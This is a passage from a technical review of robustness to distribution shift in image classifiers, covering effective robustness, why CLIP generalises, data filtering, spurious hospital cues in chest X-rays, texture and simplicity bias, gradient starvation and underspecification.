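*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted pictures. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only 5. Ranking the models by their shifted accuracy would hide the second model's larger drop.

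Their solution is to compare each model's shifted accuracy with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. The difference is the model's effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

Here acc1(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc2(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β gives the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with a given standard accuracy. To fit it, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special effort at robustness and rescaled each model's two accuracies with the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the two ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. They then plotted the rescaled accuracies against each other and fitted a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

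The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, their rebuilt ImageNet test set, can serve as a rough baseline for the two imaginary models. It predicts 68.6% accuracy for a model with a standard accuracy of 80%, and 79.7% for one with 90%. Effective robustness would then be +6.4 points for the first model and −3.7 points for the second.

A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse. If it lowers both of the model's accuracies but lowers the standard one more, it can lift the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f), which is the change in accuracy on the shifted data when the technique is added to model f to produce f′. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their relative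 robustness averaged −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on these frames than the ordinary networks.

### Why models fall on a line

The measure makes sense only because ordinary models follow the line closely, and it isn't obvious why they should. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start by observing that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted the pictures that only the less accurate model got right. These made up less than 9% of the pictures for every pair, and less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

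Suppose each model correctly classifies every picture that the weaker models do, plus some others. If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the second gets an extra tenth of the test pictures right, and the third gets another tenth. If a shift makes both of these groups of pictures grow or shrink in roughly the same proportion, the three models stay close to a line. Mania and Sra prove a general version of this, and show by example that it requires both the ordering of the models and a limit on the shift. Under a large enough shift, the same three models could score 50%, 90% and 90%. Under a shift about as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, three models that made their mistakes independently could score 65%, 57% and 83%.

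So when the shift is modest, a model can be far from the line only if it breaks the ordering, for example by recognising pictures that more accurate models miss.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, offer a theory of what sets the slope of the line. In their simplified world, each picture is a list of numbers. The two classes lie in opposite directions from a central point, blurred by noise, and the direction differs somewhat between datasets. Write θ for the direction in the training data, θ1 and θ2 for the directions in the standard and shifted tests, and s1 and s2 for how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. After a rescaling much like the logit one, the slope is

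slope = (cos(θ2, θ) · s2) / (cos(θ1, θ) · s1)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The number of training examples and the algorithm's noise affect both accuracies alike, so they cancel, leaving only the training distribution and the two tests in the formula.

The theory largely assumes, rather than proves, that data matters for robustness and algorithms do not. It supposes that every algorithm arrives at θ on average and that algorithms differ only in how widely their results vary around it. The modified losses that Puli and colleagues designed to ignore a shortcut would violate this assumption, because their results would center on a different direction. The theory explains why standard methods fall on the same line, but leaves open whether an unusual method could depart from it.

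### What moved models off the line

Taori and colleagues looked for such exceptions by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set contains. The test conditions included both artificial distortions, such as added noise or simulated fog, and natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures from a different source.

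Almost none of the robustness techniques helped with the natural shifts. Many helped with artificial distortions, but robustness to those distortions was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for deliberate attacks on the pixels.

More of the models trained on extra data rose above the line, though not by much. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on natural dataset shifts. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million pictures in a private Google collection, reached 1.1, but ResNet-101, an older design trained on the same collection, scored −0.23. These last two networks had the same extra pictures but differed in architecture and training method, so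 neither the quantity of data nor the pictures themselves were enough to put a network above the line.

These models were already trained and differed in many ways at once, so to isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second. Accuracy fell as the training set shrank, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Cutting the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125 didn't change it either. Raising effective robustness therefore requires a different kind of data, since more of the same kind only moves a model along the line.

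Algorithmic changes helped more on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. A combination of two augmentation methods gained 11.2 points of effective robustness there, although the best model trained on extra data gained 29.1. Taori and colleagues found that even a thousand times more training data left most of the accuracy gaps open. They expected that closing them would take new algorithmic ideas as well as a better understanding of how training data affects robustness.

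### What made CLIP robust

All of those models predate CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP models produced larger gains in robustness than anything before them. They lose only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, roughly half the usual drop, and hold up much better on sketches and on photographs taken from odd angles.

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. During training on pictures from the web, a contrastive loss pulls each picture's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a payphone", one for each class, and picks the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels.

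CLIP changed both the data and the algorithm, so either could explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to rule out five possible causes: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the use of language in training, the use of sentences at test time, and the contrastive loss.

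Training set size was the easiest factor to rule out, because earlier experiments that trained on random subsets of the data had shown that size affects accuracy but not effective robustness.

Testing the role of language required pictures with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and an old release of the dataset included the web address of every picture. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the title, description and tags that the photographer had written. Of 14.2 million addresses, 642,147 led to Flickr pictures in the right classes, and 463,622 of these were in the standard training set and had usable text. The text included the class name in 94% of cases. They could then use this collection, ImageNet-Captions, to train the same image network twice on the same pictures, once with captions, as in CLIP, and once with ordinary labels.

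Both kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, and neither came close to that of OpenAI's CLIP. Models that started with OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, were more accurate but had no more effective robustness.

CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr pictures with captions, are more robust than ImageNet models. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested whether the pictures could produce this robustness with hardly any language. They took a network that had learned from the YFCC pictures without text, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the full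 CLIP method. The two had similar effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the sentences used at test time, including some with random words around the class name. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Several other methods trained on ImageNet with contrastive or similar losses showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues judged that the remaining factor, the distribution of the training pictures, was almost the whole explanation.

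The evidence for this is good but has limits. Several of the models were weak. The best caption-trained network on ImageNet-Captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet when it learned from the photographers' own text, and the comparison with much stronger models is valid only if the line holds across that whole range of accuracy. The experiments also ruled out only CLIP's algorithmic changes as the explanation, not every possible change. Language still played a part in getting the data, because nobody could have consistently labelled 400 million varied web pictures, and only an algorithm that learns from captions made them usable.

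### Had CLIP already seen the test?

The answer "the training distribution" could mean that a network learns from varied pictures what objects are like in general, or merely that the web contains pictures much like those in the test. Researchers chose ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, because it looks very different from ImageNet, but the web contains many drawings, so a network trained on web images may have seen similar ones.

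Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M, a public web collection often used to train CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the drawings that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

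They then removed the close matches from the training data and trained CLIP again. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every picture in the web collection that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% that an ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would have scored. For photographs of objects in unusual positions, the same procedure deleted far fewer pictures and made almost no difference to accuracy. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

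But deleting the drawings of dogs that resemble a test drawing of a dog leaves drawings of cats, chairs and teapots in the collection, and a model could learn from these how drawings work in general. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. At least 16 million pictures in a de-duplicated LAION, or 7.9%, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The earlier study's collection still contained about 12 million renditions after it had been pruned against six test sets at once.

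CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when researchers trained it on 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance comes from training on pictures in the same style as the test images, and that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalising to new styles.

Fang and colleagues' conclusion still holds, since changing only the training pictures again changed the robustness, but the reason is different. For drawings, at least, web data helped largely by making the shift smaller, not by training the model to cope with a shift. CLIP's success with sketches is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise objects in kinds of images that the web lacks, such as those from a new medical scanner.

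### More data or better-chosen data

If the distribution matters so much, combining many sources might help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CLIP models trained on pictures from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the most effective robustness on photographs of objects at odd angles. The source made almost no difference on ImageNetV2.

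Mixing two data sources gave models intermediate robustness rather than combining the sources' strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pictures from either source alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave the same intermediate robustness. As the proportions changed, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, so engineers can estimate the effect of a new source without retraining on all the data.

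Mixing sources may still make sense for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect, because the best source for sketches may be a poor one for another shift. But a weaker source dilutes a better one, so the choice of pictures matters.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, turned this into a competition. In most machine-learning contests the data is fixed and the entrants design algorithms. In DataComp the organisers fix the training code, the architecture and the amount of computation, and the entrants choose the data. They can select from a pool of 12.8 billion pictures with captions from the web or, in a separate track, bring their own. The organisers removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from the pool, and score each dataset by training CLIP on it and running 38 tests. The largest version of the contest gives these results for the same network and the same computation:

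| Training data | Pictures with captions | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private collection | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| DataComp pool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% |
| DataComp pool, filtered | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

Training on the filtered set, about a ninth of the pool, gives ImageNet accuracy 6.9 points higher than training on the whole pool. Discarding data at random never helped, so the gain came from which pictures were kept. The filter kept a picture if an existing CLIP model scored its caption as a good match and the picture resembled those in ImageNet's training set. The second condition favours a test on ImageNet, which accounts for some of the gain. The average over all 38 tests rose by less, from 62.1% to 66.3%.

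Average accuracy on six shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 61.2% to 67.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by about the same amount, so the gain could largely reflect a model that is better overall, not one that is especially better at handling shifts. The model makes fewer errors either way, but this gain alone doesn't show that better data cures a particular weakness to shifts.

The robustness of the filtering model may also limit what such a filter can achieve. In the simplified theory of Nguyen and colleagues, filtering a noisy collection with a more robust model makes the next model more robust than training on the raw collection would, but on average never more robust than the model that did the filtering. Because a trained model selects what stays in the collection, the filtered data is also partly the product of an earlier algorithm.

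### When extra data does harm

Adding a weaker data source can dilute a better one, but researchers have found a more serious danger in medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. They trained a network to detect a disease from one hospital's images, then trained the same network on images from two hospitals, and tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups, called the worst-group accuracy.

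Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

They blame a spurious cue that exists only in the combined data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia only when the two sets are pooled, because images from the first are about five times as likely to show it. A network can easily tell the hospitals apart by traces that scanners and local procedures leave in the images, so it can use the hospital as a substitute for signs of disease.

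If this explanation is right, a network that relies on the hospital should improve on sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and on healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and get worse on everybody else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where performance on the worst group had fallen. Harm was also more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of sick patients. That could make a network less likely to diagnose the disease in any patient, but this alone doesn't readily explain gains and losses that depend on the hospital.

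The result depended on the disease. Extra data nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, which was relatively easy, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which was hard. This is possibly because networks rely less on substitute cues when the sign of disease is clear. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals often fixed the problem, but sometimes networks trained on the balanced set did worse than those trained on images from one hospital or on the unbalanced images from both. Collecting more data and removing the obvious imbalance are both reasonable, but neither is safe without testing on the separate groups.

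### Models that answer in words

The argument over data and algorithm has started again with newer recognition systems, many of which are vision-language models. These connect an image network, often a version of CLIP, to a large language model that answers questions about the picture. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found that such models were much worse than CLIP at naming the object in a picture, even when they used CLIP for their vision. They considered the way the models produce answers and the training objective as possible causes, but concluded that the cause was the data. The models contained the information needed to name the object, but could put it into words only after training on enough examples. They did better on classes that had appeared more often in training, and with enough classification data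 they matched dedicated classifiers.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the language model. They used tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as judging which point in a picture is nearer, and compared each full system with a simple readout of its own image network. The image network alone did far better, and some of the full systems scored close to chance. The visual information was still available throughout the system, but the language model used it poorly and relied instead on what it had learned from text.

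Both groups found that the model contains useful information it doesn't use, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues have the stronger case for their own task, because they changed the training data and the failure largely went away. Fu and colleagues showed where information is lost, but not why the language model doesn't use it. The reason may be how the model is built, or that the answers to many of its training questions could be guessed without the picture. Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining the system, with the same architecture and loss, on questions that can't be answered without the picture.

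## Why do learning algorithms rely on misleading cues?

Khurshudov (2015), in the blog post *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave several image classifiers a picture of a leopard-print sofa. One was CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Such a network slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a spot. CaffeNet labelled the sofa as a big cat. Services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google did no better, although he turned the sofa on its side for some of these tests.

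Khurshudov first blamed the data. A network trained on ImageNet has to tell jaguars, leopards and cheetahs apart, and the easiest way is by their spots. Jaguars have large rosettes with a dot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots. Spotted sofas are rare, and if 99 leopards and one sofa share a pattern, always answering "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. He thought enough pictures of spotted sofas would surely fix the error.

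But he didn't think this was the whole explanation. People who have never seen such a sofa still don't mistake it for a cat, and there will always be another object with an unexpected pattern. He suspected that convolutional networks were at fault, because they can count spots all over a picture without registering how the parts of the animal fit together. On this view, the training data makes a misleading cue available, but the algorithm's design leads it to rely on that cue.

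### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured a failure of this kind with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken at ten of the places on even days. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on odd days and at nine places it had never seen.

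On whole pictures, the network was wrong 19% of the time at familiar places and 41% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. Some background remains in a crop, and the cameras also differed in lighting, angle and type of flash, so the network could have learned to associate its labels with any of these. Species differences are a less likely explanation, because the two test sets had a similar mix of species.

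More training pictures from the same places hardly improved accuracy on cropped animals at new places, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the available pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The network needed about 10,000 examples of a species to reach the error rate at new places that it reached at familiar ones with 500. Beery and colleagues expected training on many more places to narrow the gap. The ability to find an animal transferred better than the ability to name it, and the average precision of their detectors fell only from about 77 at familiar places to 71 at new ones.

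*WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs, along with others from the Serengeti, to test how models handle geographical shift. The original experiment varied the test pictures but kept the algorithm fixed, so it cannot show whether a different algorithm would have learned better cues from the same ten places.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this type of failure its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the training pictures and on held-back pictures of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. They distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the way the learner combines features into a rule.

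Their simplest example is the task of sorting pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues could tell them apart: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network whose units each connect to every pixel learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the objects could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing.

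According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut, because its filters respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. The same flaw in the data can therefore mislead one architecture but not another. A convolutional network could still have counted white pixels, though, so it would not necessarily have learned shape.

### Texture or shape?

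Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, turned the leopard-print sofa into a measurement. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

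shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. Among four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four had correctly recognised the original objects and textures, so they could use either cue when it appeared alone.

Texture is a good cue on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the test pictures. Researchers redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture uninformative. The restricted network scored only 10% on the redrawn pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. The architecture could learn shape, but training on the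 original pictures did little to encourage it.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the possible causes. They first trained networks directly on pictures with conflicting cues, including large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so they have no general difficulty with shape. The researchers then varied one part of ImageNet training at a time. These are their results for versions of ResNet-50:

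| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Crop the centre of each picture instead of a random part | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Add colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| Add these more often, with larger crops and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Learn features by predicting a picture's rotation instead of its label | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Learn features by matching altered copies of a picture, with the same augmentation | 40.4% | 37.0% |
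| Replace convolution with attention, which weighs nearby parts by their content | 23.2% | 20.2% |

Random cropping, a standard augmentation, can keep as little as 8% of a picture. This often removes the object's outline but leaves its texture, which may explain why cropping pushes networks towards texture. The choice of training objective had some effect on this bias, but switching from convolution to attention had almost none, which counts against Khurshudov's suspicion that convolution itself caused it.

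Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data were the most important factor. But they got from 19.5% to 62.2% without collecting new pictures, by changing the augmentation, which is part of the algorithm. The painted version of ImageNet is a borderline case, since a program made it from the old photographs. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the images a network receives during training matter more than its architecture or objective. An engineer can change those images by collecting different pictures or altering existing ones.

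The change lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1% and raised accuracy on a set of sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%. Texture is useful for recognizing objects in ordinary photographs, so a network that neglects it can lose accuracy there. The texture-biased networks still retained information about shape. Using the features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time in pictures where the two conflicted. The later layers, which turn these features into a label, lost some of the information about shape.

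Those networks date from before 2020, but standard models still rely more on texture than on shape in newer tests. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports 70% to 80% texture answers for models such as ResNet-50. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks relied mostly on texture on a version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, while networks that also learned from language relied markedly more on shape. Results from such a small dataset are weak evidence about the largest models trained on web pictures.

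*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It compares models trained on each of three image collections, with and without a training regime that imitates the development of human vision. It reports that the regime produced models that rely on shape. If so, changing how the algorithm presents the images was enough to make models rely on shape, without changing the collections.

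The measure itself has been criticised. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test pictures in which the supposed texture still contains outlines from the object it came from, so a "texture" answer may partly depend on shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures does. A true measure of shape should have changed little. Some of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore come from the network ignoring textured backgrounds rather than recognising shapes better.

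### Simple cues crowd out better ones

Texture is often easier for a network to use than shape, and several researchers have asked whether ease alone can decide which cue it learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works for every bear except the white ones, while a complicated rule based on shape works almost perfectly. Standard training tends to find the simple rule, which is called simplicity bias.

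To define "simple" exactly, they built artificial data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was usually negative for one class and usually positive for the other, so a single cut at zero predicted the class with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers could predict the class perfectly, but only with six cuts, because the two classes alternated across seven bands of values.

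A network that minimised its error would use the 49 perfect cues. Instead, every network the researchers trained relied on the first number alone and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled that number among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. When they removed it and trained the same networks on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%, so they were large enough and had enough examples to learn the banded cues.

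In the cow example, standard training relied on the background because that gave the lower error. Here, a better rule was available, but training failed to find it, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four well-known architectures learned to use only the digit. Randomly replacing vehicles with ones from the other class made no difference to their answers, although one of the architectures could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs.

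Few real datasets contain a cue as clean as a printed digit. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are hard to define in natural pictures. They offer a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than those used in practice. The bias isn't always harmful. Many researchers think a preference for simple rules is part of the reason large networks work on new pictures, even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training pictures.

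### How learning one cue stops the learning of another

Simplicity bias describes which cue wins. Gradient starvation is one explanation of how. It depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Take an example whose correct answer is *y*, either +1 or −1, and suppose that the network gives it the score *f*. Then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−yf))

size of the push on the score = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

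The push is how strongly the example drives further change in the network. It is 0.5 at a score of zero, before the network has learned anything, and 0.018 at a score of 4 in the right direction, about 28 times weaker. Suppose a network quickly learns to use grass as a cue, and grass alone gives most pictures of cows a score of 4. Those pictures now add little to training, so they give the network little pressure to learn the shape of a cow. The few pictures of cows on sand still have a strong push, but a large network can memorise them.

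*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives it a formal definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of one feature in the data and *z*₂ the trained network's response to another. The first starves the second if

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features interact during training and the first is stronger, but only for a simplified model of very wide networks.

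A small experiment shows that a slight change in the data can make a network ignore a useful feature. The researchers trained a network on two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly, opening a narrow gap that a nearly straight boundary could pass through, the network ignored the vertical position. Training for longer or changing the optimiser or architecture didn't restore the curve. Adding a penalty on large scores to the loss did, which is good evidence for the mechanism because the penalty keeps examples from losing their influence on training too early.

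*Gradient Starvation* also describes a benefit. If the strong feature is as reliable in use as in training, starving the weak ones prevents the network from fitting accidental patterns. Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the pictures the system will be used on.

### Same data, same score, different model

If the data fully determined which cue a network learns, two networks trained in the same way on the same pictures should fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by changing the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the pictures.

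A training process is underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. Nothing in the process favors one of these models over another, so small choices that nobody thinks important determine which one it returns. One study used stress tests to reveal the differences between such models in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The tests measured accuracy on separate subgroups and on pictures from a shifted distribution, and compared results for an input and a slightly altered copy. The study found signs of underspecification in all four areas. Models with equal test scores gave noticeably different results on the stress tests, even when only the random seed had changed.

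D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the training data rewards the wrong rule, as when the background predicts "cow" better than shape does. Fixing a structural failure requires changing what training rewards, whereas fixing underspecification requires only some way to choose among equally good models. A model that behaves better may therefore be just as accurate on the ordinary test.

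Two models that differ only in their seed learn from the same pictures, so the pictures can't explain a difference between them. Neither can a fixed preference of the algorithm, such as a preference for texture. The data still plays a part because, according to D'Amour and colleagues, the training distribution doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the right rule from the spurious one. Pictures that separated the two rules would narrow the choice. Anyone who tests a single trained model may be measuring a lucky or unlucky seed, which matters for the controlled comparisons that much of the argument over data and algorithms depends on.

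### Design choices and rare cases

Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that algorithms aren't impartial and that a model's bias doesn't come only from its dataset. She also argues that changing a model's design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, which discusses her argument, engineers can fix the data only if they know in advance which attributes are responsible for the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Even then, a model can use other information in place of those attributes. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

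Compression is the clearest example of a design choice that reduces accuracy most on rare cases. To run a network on a phone or in a car, engineers often prune it (delete many of its parameters) or quantise it (store each parameter less precisely). Overall accuracy may barely change, but *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that compression made networks worse on infrequent examples, and that heavy pruning caused much more uneven harm than the quantisation methods it tested.

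An average can hide such a loss. If 1% of the pictures show people in wheelchairs, and pruning lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. Some of the damage probably also falls on blurred or ambiguous pictures of common things, because the pictures on which pruned and full networks disagreed were harder for people to classify.

FinRegLab's summary of Hooker's paper gives two more examples, the length of training and differential privacy. Both can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. Common cases dominate the average loss, so a network may still be improving on rare ones when training stops. Differential privacy guarantees that a model reveals almost nothing about whether any one example was in its training data. Engineers usually provide it by capping the influence of each example and adding noise. The model can still learn a class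 that has thousands of examples, but it may learn almost nothing about one that has only a handful.

### Amplifying a skew

A model can also make a skew in its data worse, which researchers call bias amplification. Standard training could produce this effect even when the model makes the best guess for each picture. Suppose that 60% of the people in 1,000 pictures of cooking are women, and that a classifier has to label each person as a man or a woman. In 700 pictures the answer is clear, and the classifier correctly labels 420 people as women. In the other 300 the person is too blurred to tell, so "woman" is the best guess for each, since it is right 60% of the time. The classifier therefore labels 720 of the 1,000 people, or 72%, as women.

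The data was skewed, but the extra 12 points came from always choosing the more likely label. A classifier that guessed "woman" for a random 60% of the blurred pictures would keep the original proportion, but it would label only about 156 of them correctly instead of 180. If the data had equal numbers of men and women, neither guess would be more accurate, so training would not favour either.

Shortcuts can add to this. Geirhos and colleagues warn that a model can perform well on average by working well for the majority group, even if its error rates are high for everyone else. If those errors affect who uses the system, later data may contain even fewer people from outside the majority.

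### Do all these effects depend on flawed data?

Someone who blames the data can reply that each of these effects depends on a property of the data. Simplicity bias does no harm if the simple cue doesn't predict the label. Pruning could not damage rare cases if there were none, and equal numbers of men and women would remove the amplification in the cooking example. The texture experiments support this reply, because the same ResNet-50 came to rely mainly on shape once texture no longer predicted the label.

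The reply is right that better data would often prevent the failure, but it doesn't follow that the data is to blame, because the failure also depends on the algorithm. The stars and moons misled only a network that could easily use position, and the printed digits misled only one that stopped learning once it had found an easy cue. In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, the information needed for a perfect score was present 49 times over. Calling that dataset flawed because it also contained an easier cue sets a standard that natural pictures can't meet, since real cows mostly stand on grass and real leopards have spots.

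The standard is also hard to apply in advance. A photographer can take pictures of cows away from grass once someone has noticed the link between them. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that large and varied datasets still contain many shortcuts, some of them patterns almost invisible to people. Collecting more pictures in the same way tends to preserve these links, as happened with the camera traps. An algorithm that relied on several cues instead of mainly one would give some protection against links nobody had noticed.

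The clearest evidence that the algorithm is at fault, however, comes from experiments on artificial data, where researchers can be certain that a better cue was available. On natural photographs, altering the training images produced the largest changes in what networks rely on, while replacing convolution with attention had very little effect. This only partly supports the data explanation for reliance on texture, because some of those alterations were augmentation.

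## Does a better algorithm fix failures when the data stays the same?

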